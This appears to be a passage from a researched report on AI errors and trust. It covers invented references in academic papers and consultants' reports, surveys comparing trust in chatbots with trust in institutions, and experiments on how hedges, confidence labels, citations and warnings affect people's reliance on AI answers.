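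Most of the increase came from papers in which no more than a tenth of the references were unmatched, so a few fraudulent papers full of fake references don't explain it. Most likely, authors ask a chatbot for sources, get a list that mixes real and invented ones, and don't look them all up. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten models, found no formal citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't request any, and concludes that invented citations are "induced, not intrinsic". This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that gives no references can't invent any, but it does show that authors should be careful when they ask for citations. Comparing models also helps, since accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% for citations that three or more models agreed on.

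Preprint moderators and journals catch few invented references. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in accepted ones, but an estimated 78.8% of all invented references still got through. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Unlike an opponent in a court case, who gains by exposing a fake citation, a peer reviewer gains nothing by looking up references.

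An invented reference doesn't make a paper's findings wrong, and many invented references probably support background remarks. The greater danger may be that they make later checks less reliable. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so they would have accepted an invented reference that enough authors had copied. A reference made up by a chatbot could likewise mislead someone who checks a chatbot's answer against the literature.

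Consultants' reports have the same weakness. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee to the Australian government after a university researcher noticed invented references in its report. Hale (2026) reported in TechRadar that a KPMG report about AI also contained hallucinations. A refund punishes a firm more directly than a correction punishes a journal, but it still depends on an outsider checking the references.

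### Have these errors changed public trust?

Judges have worried that AI errors could damage trust in courts. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* quotes Linda Kevins, a New York judge, who warned that invented opinions were "potentially harming the reputation of judges and courts" falsely named as their authors. Her fear is reasonable, but it doesn't measure public trust. Charlotin counted decisions and Zhao and colleagues counted references, and neither surveyed the public.

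AI errors could either lower or raise trust in an institution. When a judge fines a lawyer over invented cases, a newspaper reader mostly learns about that lawyer and ChatGPT, and may even be reassured that the court noticed. A ruling in which the judge relied on an invented case would be much harder to excuse. But readers may not distinguish the lawyer's error from the judge's, just as readers in Longoni and colleagues' studies blamed one state's algorithm for the failure of another state's.

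Public trust may also depend more on publicity than on the number of errors. The 2,334 court cases were caught over more than three years, and many made the news. The 146,932 invented references are an estimate for a single year, and most remain unnoticed in published papers. If people judge institutions by the scandals they hear about, courts could lose more trust than journals because they catch more of the fakes.

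## Does trust in chatbots replace trust in institutions or depend on it?

Some people who lose trust in a government or a newspaper may take their questions to a chatbot instead. Others may trust a chatbot only because they trust the institutions behind it. The correlations published so far fit the second idea slightly better, but they come from one-off surveys, which can't show whether using AI changes trust in institutions.

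### Two hypotheses

The transfer hypothesis is that people who trust institutions also trust the AI that those institutions build, regulate or use. For example, a taxpayer who trusts the tax office believes its chatbot. The substitution hypothesis is that people who distrust institutions turn to AI as a less corrupt alternative. Someone who thinks local officials are corrupt might ask a chatbot about a building permit because it doesn't take bribes. Jeff Sebo, who directs a centre for ethics and policy at New York University, says in CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) that chatbots can seem neutral, while politicians often appear distant and self-interested.

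| | Transfer | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| People who trust institutions more | Trust AI more | Trust AI less |
| The link is strongest for | AI the institution builds, regulates or uses | AI that seems independent of the institution |
| After a scandal at the institution | Trust in its AI falls | Trust in independent AI rises |

A positive correlation between trust in chatbots and trust in institutions isn't enough to show that one depends on the other, because some people trust nearly everything and others trust nearly nothing. Chatbots could also replace institutions for some people while others trust chatbots because they trust institutions, and these effects could cancel out, leaving no correlation.

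People can also use a chatbot in place of an institution without distrusting the institution. Many of the younger AI users in KFF's March poll had no regular doctor or couldn't get an appointment, which is weak evidence of whether they trust doctors.

### What the 58% measures

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit research group, runs international surveys about AI called Global Dialogues. It had run seven rounds by the end of 2025, each with about 1,000 participants. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* states that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives, and CleanTechnica repeats the claim.

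The 58% appears to be the share of participants who trust their chatbot, not the share who trust it more than elected officials. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in the fourth round, 58% of 1,052 participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025) gives these shares as 58% and 30%.

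The fourth-round figures imply that at least 30% of participants trust their chatbot but not officials, even if everyone who trusts officials also trusts their chatbot. The share who trust their chatbot more than officials could be well above 30%, and could even be 58% by coincidence, because someone who trusts both may still trust the chatbot more.

How many people trust both also matters for the two hypotheses:

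| | Trust both | Only the chatbot | Only officials | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest possible transfer | 28% | 30% | 0% | 42% |
| No relationship | 16% | 42% | 12% | 30% |
| Strongest possible substitution | 0% | 58% | 28% | 14% |

In every row, 58% trust chatbots and 28% trust officials, so the headline figures fit both hypotheses equally well. CIP has published the dataset, so anyone could count how many people trust both.

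The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that, when asked for a direct comparison, 37% of participants thought AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. CleanTechnica reports that only 3.7% were willing to let AI make the actual choice. The data therefore support the claim that more participants trusted chatbots than trusted politicians, but not that most participants trusted chatbots more.

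### Where chatbots rank

Agnew, CIP's research director, gives exact shares for some of the other comparisons:

| | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 56.6% | 15.5% |
| Faith and community leaders | 44.2% | about 29% |
| AI companies | 34.6% | 36.9% |

(The distrust figure for faith and community leaders is calculated from the gap reported in the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*.)

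Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked above chatbots. This counts against a simple version of substitution in which people have given up on institutions in general. The low trust in AI companies is some evidence against transfer, in which people trust a chatbot because they trust its maker. But users may judge a chatbot by their own experience and the company by news coverage.

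The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* suggests that one of the largest "institutional trust transfers" in recent history may be under way, though it adds that it is too early to tell. By "transfer" it means that trust is moving from governments to algorithms, so that one replaces the other. The figures don't show this movement. Trust in politicians was low long before chatbots, and a person can start trusting a chatbot without losing any trust in parliament.

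### Who took part

CIP recruits participants through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online research. Banks, writing for Prolific, explains that the company sets a quota for each region in proportion to its population, so Southeast Asia gets 8.5% of the places. Where Prolific has many members, it also balances the sample by sex and country. In regions that are harder to reach, places go to whoever signs up first. Participants spend about half an hour in an online discussion in one of seven languages.

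*The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026), a paper by a CIP researcher, measures how closely the samples match the world's population. Gender was almost perfectly balanced. But when Hadfield combined country, gender and age, about 66% of the average sample was in the wrong group, compared with 21% for the best possible sample of 1,000. Weighting can correct some of this, but it makes the estimates less precise. The fourth round was as precise as a random sample of about 233 people, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points on the 58%, instead of 3. A gap of 30 points would still be clear with that margin.

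The bigger problem is that an online panel misses some people altogether. Rural people were badly underrepresented, and the participants were enthusiastic users of AI, with 67% using it for emotional support at least monthly. In Pew's February 2026 survey, about half of American adults never used chatbots. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* bases the conclusion in its title on a 2024 survey that asked the same questions of 1,510 American adults from Prolific and 1,099 from the polling firm Ipsos.

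This helps explain why the results differ so much from the Reuters Institute's, in which people trusted chatbots less than news in general. Trust in chatbot news was 20% overall but 44% among its users, so a sample full of users would close much of the gap with CIP. CIP also asked a different question, whether the chatbot would act in the person's best interests, and someone could say yes while doubting the accuracy of its news. Finally, CIP compared chatbots with politicians, whom people trust less than news organisations.

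People express much less trust when asked about companies. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), a survey of attitudes to brands by the polling firm Morning Consult, ranks AI as the tenth most distrusted of 198 categories and finds that trust is falling even as use rises. This is consistent with CIP's finding that people trust AI companies much less than chatbots.

### Trust in government and in its AI

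The best evidence that trust in government carries over to its use of AI comes from a 2025 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Participants said how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes, such as lower costs, fair treatment and protection of personal data. On average, 35% were not confident of any of the six, according to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026). People who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic, and the strongest predictor of optimism was confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately.

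The link is partly built into the question, because a person who thinks government agencies treat people unfairly will doubt that they would use AI fairly, whatever that person thinks of AI. Countries with high trust in institutions weren't consistently more optimistic. The share of people confident of none of the six outcomes rises from 24% of those under 30 to 41% of those aged 50 or over. Trust in national government varies little with age, so something else must explain that rise.

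### DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China

A better test is to compare two chatbots with different links to the same government. In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both a Chinese AI product and a foreign one. Between February and April 2025, respondents rated ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from 1 to 5 on competence and reliability ("cognitive trust") and on how much they felt understood and supported ("affective trust"). They also rated their trust in the government and the Communist Party.

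The table compares people one standard deviation below the average in institutional trust with people one standard deviation above it:

| | Low institutional trust | High institutional trust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, cognitive trust | 3.36 | 3.81 | 0.45 |
| ChatGPT, cognitive trust | 3.38 | 3.62 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek, affective trust | 3.20 | 3.68 | 0.48 |
| ChatGPT, affective trust | 3.11 | 3.25 | 0.14 |

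People who trusted institutions more also trusted ChatGPT more, although China restricts access to it and users often need a VPN (a service that gets around such blocks). That part of the pattern looks like a general tendency to trust, or to pick high numbers in surveys. Subtracting it gives a rough estimate of transfer:

transfer = difference for DeepSeek − difference for ChatGPT

This comes to 0.21 points for cognitive trust and 0.34 for affective trust, both modest on a five-point scale. Patriotism might explain them just as well as a transfer of trust does, since patriotic people may trust the government and also prefer a Chinese product.

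Huang and colleagues suggest that people with low institutional trust may see ChatGPT as more independent, which would mean that trust in a chatbot was replacing trust in institutions. Their figures offer little support for this, because these people rated ChatGPT and DeepSeek almost equally for competence and reported slightly higher affective trust in DeepSeek.

But the "low" group wasn't very distrustful. Average institutional trust was 3.67, and one standard deviation below that is 2.90, close to the middle of the scale. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who strongly distrust their government, the group most relevant to whether trust in chatbots replaces trust in institutions. Some participants may also have been guarded in answering questions about the Party, even anonymously. The sample was mostly young, and the students were 19 on average.

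### Attitudes in 24 countries

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) describes both hypotheses and calls transfer the "stewardship pathway". The study uses World Values Survey responses from 40,960 people in 24 countries, who were asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Among those who gave an opinion, 57% said good.

The strongest predictor of how favourably people viewed AI was whether they thought science and technology make the world better. Trust in institutions had no consistent effect. In some groups, people who saw institutions as competent and honest were more favourable to AI. But in the model that pooled all the countries and took hundreds of other answers into account, confidence in government sometimes predicted a less favourable view.

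Flanders and Nungsari also sorted people into 11 groups by their values, without using their opinions of AI. The group most favourable to AI (62%) had relatively weak confidence in institutions, but a religious group closer to the institutional mainstream was nearly as favourable (61%). This pattern could arise if transfer occurred in some people and substitution in others, or if neither occurred. Differences between the groups accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in opinion of AI.

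Flanders and Nungsari accept that their data can't identify either process, because nobody asked people whether they wanted AI to replace a particular institution. Asking whether AI is good for humanity is also very different from asking whether to believe a chatbot's answer. For direct evidence of substitution, they cite a 2024 study by Molina and Sundar on content moderation (deciding which posts a website should remove), which found that distrust in humans can be associated with greater trust in AI.

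### AI credibility scores for news

*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,000 people recruited through Prolific each rated 21 political headlines from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for how likely they would be to share them. One group saw no label. The others saw ratings of political bias from GroundNews, the same ratings reversed, or an assessment by ChatGPT that ranged from "accurate" to "inaccurate".

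GroundNews raised accuracy ratings the most, with ChatGPT close behind, so the title overstates the result. But ChatGPT raised willingness to share the most and worked more evenly across political groups, while GroundNews was less persuasive among conservatives. The numbers of likes, comments and shares shown with the headlines made no significant difference.

ChatGPT's even results fit substitution if conservatives distrust media ratings and see AI as neutral. But ChatGPT's label rated a headline's accuracy, while GroundNews's described political bias, which is less useful for judging accuracy. Testing the effect of the source would require showing everyone the same verdict, attributed to ChatGPT for some people and to an institution for others. The study also compared people by politics instead of by trust in institutions, and people can be conservative without distrusting newspapers.

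### What panel data would add

A survey might find that heavy chatbot users trust the government less than other people do. Using chatbots might have lowered their trust, or people who already distrusted the government might have turned to chatbots. Age could also explain the correlation, if younger people used chatbots more and trusted the government less for reasons unrelated to chatbots. A larger sample would measure the correlation more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

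Panel data, which come from asking the same people repeatedly, would show which change came first. With surveys a year apart, researchers could estimate two equations:

trust in institutions now = *a* + *b* × trust a year ago + *c* × AI use a year ago

AI use now = *d* + *e* × AI use a year ago + *f* × trust a year ago

If *c* is negative, people who used AI more tended to lose trust afterwards. If *f* is negative, people with less trust tended to take up AI, as substitution predicts. Both could be true. With three or more surveys, researchers could also compare each person's answers over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as a trusting personality.

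CIP repeats some of its questions, but it reports totals for each round. Agreement that AI could make better decisions than government representatives rose slightly over three rounds in 2025. Totals can't show whether the people who came to agree were also losing trust in their governments, or whether the rise came from a slightly different mix of participants.

Panel studies can still mislead when something else changes at the same time, such as when a political scandal damages trust just as a new chatbot becomes popular. Experiments avoid this problem. Flanders and Nungsari propose telling all participants about an AI system with the same abilities, while varying who runs it, owns it and benefits from it, and how much humans oversee it. If the substitution hypothesis is right, people who distrust officials should like the system better when it replaces officials than when it assists them.

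That experiment would test what attracts people to AI, but not how years of using it affect their trust in institutions. To study that, researchers could give a random half of a group a paid chatbot subscription and compare the two halves' trust a year later. The study might miss a real effect, though, because the other half could still use free chatbots.

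## Do stated uncertainty and cited sources help people judge an answer?

A chatbot can help users decide whether to act on an answer by stating its uncertainty or linking to its sources. Both have improved people's judgement in experiments, though mostly with an AI that was wrong half the time. With a more reliable AI, hedges such as "I'm not sure" help only if it attaches them mainly to its weaker answers. Sources seem to help most when people open them, which most people don't do.

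### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resource they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight right. In the first group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems..." In the second, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but..." The third group saw no hedges.

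| | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

(People in the first row never saw the AI's answers, so 58.4% is how often they reached the same answer on their own.)

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People without AI still did best, probably because they looked things up. This group reported searching the internet for an estimated 93% of questions, compared with 19% for people who saw AI answers without hedges.

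A direct comparison of first-person and impersonal hedges found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy, which weakens the case for first-person wording. The impersonal hedge also had a larger effect on the answers it was attached to. In the impersonal group, agreement was 84.7% for answers without a hedge and 70.9% for answers with one, compared with 79.5% and 73.4% in the first-person group. First-person hedges may have made people warier of the whole system, since that group also did well on answers without a hedge (73.6% correct). They were also less keen to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges), which could discourage companies from adding such hedges to their chatbots.

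### When a hedge helps

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was wrong. The hedges probably helped because they made people doubt the answers and turn to other sources, which were better than an AI that was wrong half the time.

With a more reliable AI, the result could reverse. In the first-person group, a hedge on a wrong answer raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, a gain of 8.4 percentage points. A hedge on a right answer lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%, a loss of 3.0 points. If a share *r* of the hedged answers are right, then

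change in accuracy on hedged answers = (1 − *r*) × 8.4 − *r* × 3.0

This is above zero only when *r* is below about 74%. For impersonal hedges, the gain was 15.2 points and the loss was 11.7, so *r* must be below about 57%.

An AI that is right 91% of the time and hedges at random would therefore make its users slightly less accurate, for the same reason that User B lost points by rejecting answers at random. But if the same AI used first-person hedges only on a group of answers of which half were wrong, users' accuracy on that group would rise by about 2.7 points. The limits are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error. Whatever the exact limits, a hedge is useful if the hedged answers are wrong often enough, however reliable the AI is overall.

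### Labels that point the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match whether it is right. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on ten puzzles. The label matched the advice's correctness on eight of the 20 puzzles (high for right, low for wrong), was reversed on seven, and was medium on five.

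Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label fitted, but by only 2 points when the label was reversed.

Much of the damage seems to have come from people rejecting correct advice. When correct advice carried a low-confidence label, people who started with a wrong answer rejected it far more often than they accepted it. With a high-confidence label, they accepted it more often than not. Confident wrong advice also did harm, but most people who started with the right answer kept it.

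Fregosi and colleagues compared labels that always matched whether an answer was correct with labels that always indicated the opposite. They call these labels calibrated and miscalibrated, although model calibration is normally a property of many answers, not of a single one. Real models fall between these extremes, so the 20-point gain is close to a best case. When Steyvers and colleagues matched a model's wording to its internal confidence, users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones but still made many mistakes.

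The 20 and the 2 are hard to interpret for two reasons. Nobody saw the advice without a label, so the experiment can't show how much the good labels added. Each puzzle also had the same label for everyone, so the puzzles in one set may have been harder.

Participants saw both high-confidence and low-confidence labels in one session. The labels matched the accuracy of the advice on 8 of 15 puzzles, barely better than chance, yet people gave them a lot of weight. They rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 and 1.87 on a four-point scale), but whether the label matched hardly affected these ratings (2.21 and 2.09). A developer who relied on user ratings would have more reason to make the system sound sure than to make its confidence accurate.

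Even an accurate confidence label may confuse people, because they disagree about what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users about designs that showed figures such as 85%. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

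In another experiment, with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that indicators of confidence and sources had small effects on how people saw a chatbot. These effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right, which is reasonable because they no longer needed the indicators to judge it. But the experiment measured people's impressions, so it doesn't show whether the indicators would have stopped anyone from acting on a wrong answer.

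### Explanations, sources and contradictions

AI answers usually come with an explanation, links or both. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of explanations and links in an experiment with 308 people. Each person was asked eight factual questions with two possible answers. An AI called Theta gave the right answer half the time, and its answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both.

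| Shown with the answer | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Users' accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | Users' accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

(The last two columns are calculated from the other two, on the assumption that people would agree equally often with a more reliable AI.)

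When answers were shown on their own, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones. This was because the questions came from books of surprising facts, and most people in a pilot had got them wrong.

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it for wrong ones. But the last column shows why removing explanations would be a mistake. On these figures, sources alone give the best results only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, sources with an explanation do better because people accept more of the right answers. Sources alone could still make sense where one wrong answer would do great harm.

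*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a comparison of tools for judging AI output, suggests that explanations might cause less overreliance if they gave evidence without recommending a verdict. The explanations in the study did recommend one, so it did not test this idea.

Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Even when the explanation contradicted itself, people agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time, compared with 83% when it didn't. Noticing the contradictions helped some people, but the difference could also partly reflect those three questions.

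### What people do with links

In the same experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a link, 24% if they had links but didn't open any, and 19.5% if they had no links. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. They also spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes versus 1.1).

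Even the people who clicked on the links accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. All the links were real and relevant, and the linked pages were mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant sources might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults AI search answers on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding links raised trust in the answers equally, whether the links were valid, broken or invented. People shown links also clicked more and spent longer on the results. Links therefore encouraged some checking, but they also raised trust among people who didn't check.

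In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ChatGPT any ten questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. Some participants received links from other people's questions instead of the proper ones. They trusted the answers less than participants with proper links did, but Ding and colleagues report that even these random citations raised trust compared with none.

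The two studies differ on whether people trust answers with bad links less than answers with good ones, possibly because of their designs. Each of Ding's participants saw the same kind of link throughout, so seeing one unrelated address could have lowered their trust in all the later answers. An invented link can have a plausible address, so a reader may need to open it to find out that it is fake.

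Participants in Ding's experiment checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), and "checking" meant hovering over a link to see its address. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues take this as support for the theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them. But this is a correlation, and people may have checked because they already had doubts, or started to doubt because of what they saw. Nobody scored the answers for accuracy, so the lower trust may have reflected better or worse judgement.

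Stated uncertainty might prompt more people to open the cited source. Sohn, Hong and Park found in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* that people opened the source 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it didn't. After opening it, they accepted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. But this was a pilot study with six people, and its figures are odd. They imply that people who didn't open the source accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source and only about 62% of those with a matching one, though they had no way to know which was which.

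### Cheaper checking, or a substitute for it

A link can affect the decision to check in two opposite ways. Roughly speaking, checking is worthwhile when its expected benefit is greater than its cost in time and effort:

benefit of checking = chance the answer is wrong × chance the check finds the error × cost of the error

Suppose the airline passenger thinks there is a 10% chance that the chatbot is wrong about free changes, that a check would find an error 80% of the time, and that the error would cost $75. Checking is then worth 0.10 × 0.80 × $75 = $6. If finding the fare conditions takes 15 minutes and the passenger values time at 50 cents a minute, the check takes $7.50 worth of time and isn't worth doing. A link straight to the right page cuts the time to one minute, worth 50 cents, which makes the check worthwhile.

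But the link may also make the answer look better supported. If it persuades the passenger that the chance of an error is only 0.5%, checking seems worth 30 cents, less than the 50 cents it costs. The passenger then skips the check, even though it has become 15 times cheaper. That is a bad decision if the real chance of an error is still 10%.

Trusting an answer more because it has a link is sensible if answers with links are more reliable, or if the link goes to an authoritative source, such as the airline's own fare page. It is less sensible when many links don't support the text beside them, as Oumi found with Google's AI Overviews. People also take shortcuts when they check links. One participant in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues assumed that an answer was right if the title of the linked page agreed with it.

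Designers could try to make properly checking a source almost as easy as glancing at its title. Warren and colleagues describe earlier research in which people engaged more with evidence when it opened inside the page, for example in a drop-down panel, than when they had to follow a link.

### PaperTrail

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea further by tying each claim in an answer to the evidence for it. The system is for researchers who ask a chatbot about scientific papers. Before anyone asks a question, a language model splits each paper into separate claims, and a search finds the sentences that support each one. When a user asks a question, one model writes the answer and another splits it into claims, which the system then matches with those in the papers.

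Clicking on a claim in the answer brings up the matching claim and evidence from the paper. A side panel lists the relevant claims, using one colour for those the answer included and another for those it left out, and a bar shows the proportion included. The list of omissions is unusual and valuable, because a reader can't learn from ordinary citations about an exception that the answer never mentions.

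To test it, 26 NASA researchers each edited two AI drafts of about 300 words on papers about Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft. For the other, they used an ordinary interface that showed the source passage behind a sentence. Average trust in the language model was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the ordinary interface. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft people kept:

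reliance = 1 − word changes ÷ words in the longer version

This was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were more suspicious of the model when they used PaperTrail, but they didn't edit its text any more than they did without it.

The study conditions discouraged extra checking. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to process each new question. Participants also rated PaperTrail harder to use. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." PaperTrail might do better if it ran faster and people had time to learn it.

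The reliance measure counts changed words, so replacing a false number scores the same as replacing an adjective for style. A person who checked a good draft and rightly left it alone would score as completely reliant. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not count how many errors people caught, and with only 26 participants, they could have missed a moderate change in editing.

PaperTrail's output needs some checking too, because language models do most of the splitting and matching. In a test on biomedical abstracts, the system found 88% of the claims that human readers had marked. On a second set of claims, which another language model had written, it found 62%. If the system misses a relevant claim in the paper, that claim can't appear in the list of omissions.

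### What assistants show now

Commercial assistants are much simpler. Warren and colleagues report that links are now a common feature of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For most answers, the user's main clue to the model's internal confidence is the wording, which is a poor guide.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) measured how people use the references in several AI assistants. Even on ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, people hovered over references only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Satisfaction was high anyway, even with the Chinese assistant Qwen, whose references were less accurate. On every platform, people hovered more often than they clicked, which suggests that a preview of the relevant passage would reach more people than a link alone.

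A link also doesn't show how the system used the page. In Ding's experiment, the software searched for sources only after ChatGPT had written the answer, so even the proper citations played no part in producing it. A page found afterward can still confirm a claim, but it can't show where the claim came from. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, some thought its citations explained how it had reached the answer.

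Most links also don't show how much of the answer they support. The page linked at the end of the airline chatbot's answer might confirm the $75 fee but give a different time limit for free changes, and the passenger would have to read the page to find out.

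## Do warnings, forced reflection and training reduce overreliance?

When people are made to think before accepting an AI's answer, they often follow wrong advice less often, but they tend to follow correct advice less often too. General warnings, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", have had little effect in experiments. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising, though the evidence comes from small groups using a simulated AI. Training has had mixed results.

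### Three ways to present the same advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of changing an AI's advice to make people think harder about it. The 400 participants, all in the United States, answered two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. About half of the advice was bad.

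One group saw the plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a disclaimer telling them to verify it. A third saw the advice with the model's less certain words highlighted, in red if the model had given the word a probability below about 37% and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. The last group had to work out the answer themselves, because the advice supported an LSAT option without naming it or left out the final step of the estimate.

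Bo and colleagues used Schemmer's relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, but they also counted it as good self-reliance when people kept a wrong answer and the AI's answer was wrong too. As before, the amount by which the two figures add up to more than 1 reflects how well people tell good advice from bad.

| LSAT questions | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Excess over 1 |
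|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Highlighted words | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Unstated answer | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

(The last column is calculated from the other two.)

People followed bad advice 56% of the time when it was shown plain and 37% to 44% of the time in the other groups, though the drop with the disclaimer was only borderline statistically significant. With highlighting, people also seemed to follow good advice less often (52%, compared with 66%), so highlighting mostly made them warier.

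The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the study's overall measure:

appropriate reliance ratio = relative AI reliance ÷ (1 − relative self-reliance)

This was 1.17 with plain advice and 1.62 with the disclaimer. The result is surprising because the researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so nobody could verify much. Perhaps the disclaimer made people reread the argument. The difference could also be luck, since it rests on two LSAT questions and did not recur in the estimation task. If none of the three changes worked in either task, at least one of the six comparisons would still reach significance by chance about a quarter of the time.

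The trade-off is clearer in the estimation task, where people could move part of the way towards the AI's number. On the loosest definition, any such move counted as reliance. When the AI's number was worse than their own, people moved towards it 57% of the time if the advice left out its final step, compared with 85% for plain advice. But they also moved less often when the AI's number was better (67%, compared with 91%), and they took nearly twice as long over the advice.

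None of the changes significantly affected final accuracy in either task. On the LSAT questions, people got 36% right alone and 46% right with AI advice. They would have got 62% right if they had chosen the correct answer whenever either they or the AI had it.

People's confidence was no help in spotting these mistakes, because on the LSAT questions it rose more after they followed bad advice or rejected good advice than after they made good decisions. Among the individual groups, this pattern was statistically clear only in the highlighting group. The disclaimer again did better, because people who saw it gained less confidence after following bad advice than after following good advice.

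### General warnings

A disclaimer under every answer may stop working once people get used to it. In two experiments, ChatGPT's standing notice ("ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.") had no measurable effect on people's decisions or beliefs.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the warning on 186 medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three cases, then read an explanation, presented as ChatGPT's, of why the other diagnosis was correct. They switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. But they switched so seldom without the warning that it had little room to reduce switching. The cases were also ambiguous by design, so switching wasn't necessarily a mistake. The result is also imprecise, as the warning could have halved the odds of switching or doubled them.

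*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the same notice with 603 Americans in the first of two experiments. Most of them read a one-sided, ChatGPT-generated article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. The notice changed neither their trust in AI nor their agreement with the article's claims. A longer passage shown before the article, explaining that AI can be biased and invent facts, lowered trust in AI but not agreement with the claims. People may have become more suspicious of AI in general without knowing what was wrong with this article.

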